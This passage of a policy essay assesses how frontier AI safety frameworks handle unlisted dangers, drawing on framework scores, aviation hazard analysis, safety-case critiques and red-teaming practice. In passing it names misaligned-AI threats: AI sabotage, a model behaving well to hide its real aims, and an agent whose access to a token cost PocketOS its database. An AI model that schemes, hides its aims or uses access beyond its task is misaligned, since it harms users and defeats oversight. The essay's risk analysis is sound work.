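| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
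| Automated research | Neither outside users nor malicious employees will gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

These are universal negatives, softened by words such as "significantly" and "unlikely". For each threat, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. It does not promise to meet every standard regardless of what its competitors do. It can continue development if it judges that the benefits justify the risk, but it has to explain why.

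The claim that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself covers more than the named threats. If a developer could show that a model had no dangerous goals, that would be evidence against any plot by the model, including ones nobody has imagined. It would not rule out a mistake, such as recommending the microbe.

For everything else, the policy requires the company to explain how it chose its threats, give any other relevant considerations and assess overall risk. None of this is a claim that the unlisted routes are safe, so a reader cannot treat the overall assessment as an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. The total from a fault tree has the same limitation, because a branch may be missing.

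### How well the frameworks search for unlisted dangers

A company can look for dangers outside the list through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful behaviour without a fixed set of dangers to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies commit to this kind of search. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% for a bare reference, 50% for a moderately detailed approach and 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

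| Company | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The column for identifying risks combines several criteria, including how well a company covers known risks. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown ones. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but no more than 10% on finding unknown risks.

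The scores measure written commitments, and a company may search more widely than its framework promises. Anthropic, for example, published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count it because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. The researchers also work for or with SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Google DeepMind's current promise to keep looking for other areas of risk is better than no promise, but it would probably still score poorly because it describes no method.

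Experience in aviation suggests that the gap matters. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers had to make sure that the requirements dealt with all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control system's requirements did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize Guaranteed Safe AI for covering only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering and leaving out hazard analysis.

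Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI have the same weakness. In established industries, engineers begin by studying a system and its surroundings for hazards, then reduce those hazards throughout design and use. An aircraft, for example, is safe because of decisions its engineers made during development, and its test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly start from a few dangerous abilities and argue, after the model is built, that it lacks them.

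They also question definitions that set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If giving a model the wrong goal counted as a hazard only once somebody could foresee damage on that scale, the definition would leave out faults whose consequences nobody has worked out yet.

Feakins and colleagues give an example safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", but it examines only two dangers: weapons, and a model that behaves well to hide its real aims. They offer it as an illustration, so it need not be complete. A real safety case with that top claim would need a reason to think two dangers were enough.

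In their April 2026 list of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues separate gaps in practice from gaps in method. Companies concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less attention to the tools, access and surroundings that people give it. Ziosi and colleagues regard this mainly as a gap in practice, a failure to apply what is already known. With this focus, companies can miss harms like the loss of PocketOS's database, which depended on an access token within the agent's reach.

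Unknown risks and events without precedent are harder to find, because the established methods fall short. In HAZOP, engineers take each part of a process and ask what would happen if there were no flow, more flow or less flow. This method works best when a system has a definite intended use to deviate from, which a general-purpose model lacks. Databases of past AI incidents contain mainly what people chose to report, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and they cannot include a kind of accident that has never happened. Published catalogues of AI risks reduce blind spots, but they can also seem more complete than they are.

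### What a short list makes possible and what it hides

A short list of dangers makes duties easier to enforce. Under SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could decide whether a company ran a promised test of whether its model helps with biological weapons much more easily than whether the company had considered everything that might go wrong. Stelling and colleagues already criticise frameworks for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and a duty to prevent all catastrophes would encourage companies to use more of them.

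Naming a danger also makes it possible to prepare for it. Researchers can spend months building a good test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, use it to compare models and agree in advance how to respond to a bad result. OpenAI had a category and a threshold for cyberattacks before it had a model that could meet them, so it recognised Astra's abilities as a reason for stronger safeguards. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

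The objection to short lists is that they also determine where money and attention go. Nine of the twelve companies in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues tracked between two and four areas of danger, and most did not explain why they had left others out. Cohere, which did explain, excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI partly because studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity". Weak evidence is a fair reason to doubt an alarming forecast but a poor reason to stop checking for the danger. Companies are most likely to miss the dangers that are least understood, just as a list made this way in 1930 would have included fire and poisoning but not damage to the ozone layer.

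A list can also determine whether a company uses protections that would help against dangers not on it. According to the same review of OpenAI's framework, cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Monitoring an AI for hidden aims could help whatever those aims were, but here it depended on the model first proving good at hacking. A company could avoid this by applying its most general safeguards to every capable model and using the thresholds only to add specific ones.

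Legislators can require both a list of dangers and a search for unlisted ones, as the EU code does. They can make the search enforceable by regulating how companies carry it out. An inspector cannot confirm that a company has found every unlisted danger, but can check whether it gave outside testers a month with the model, the tools that customers will have and permission to report anything. The law could also require the company to publish how often the testers were still finding new kinds of problem. If six of their 200 reports each described a kind of problem that appeared in no other report, the Good–Turing estimate would give a 3% chance that the next report would reveal another new kind. That would be a good reason to keep testing, but a figure near zero would apply only to those testers and the ways they had tried to use the model.
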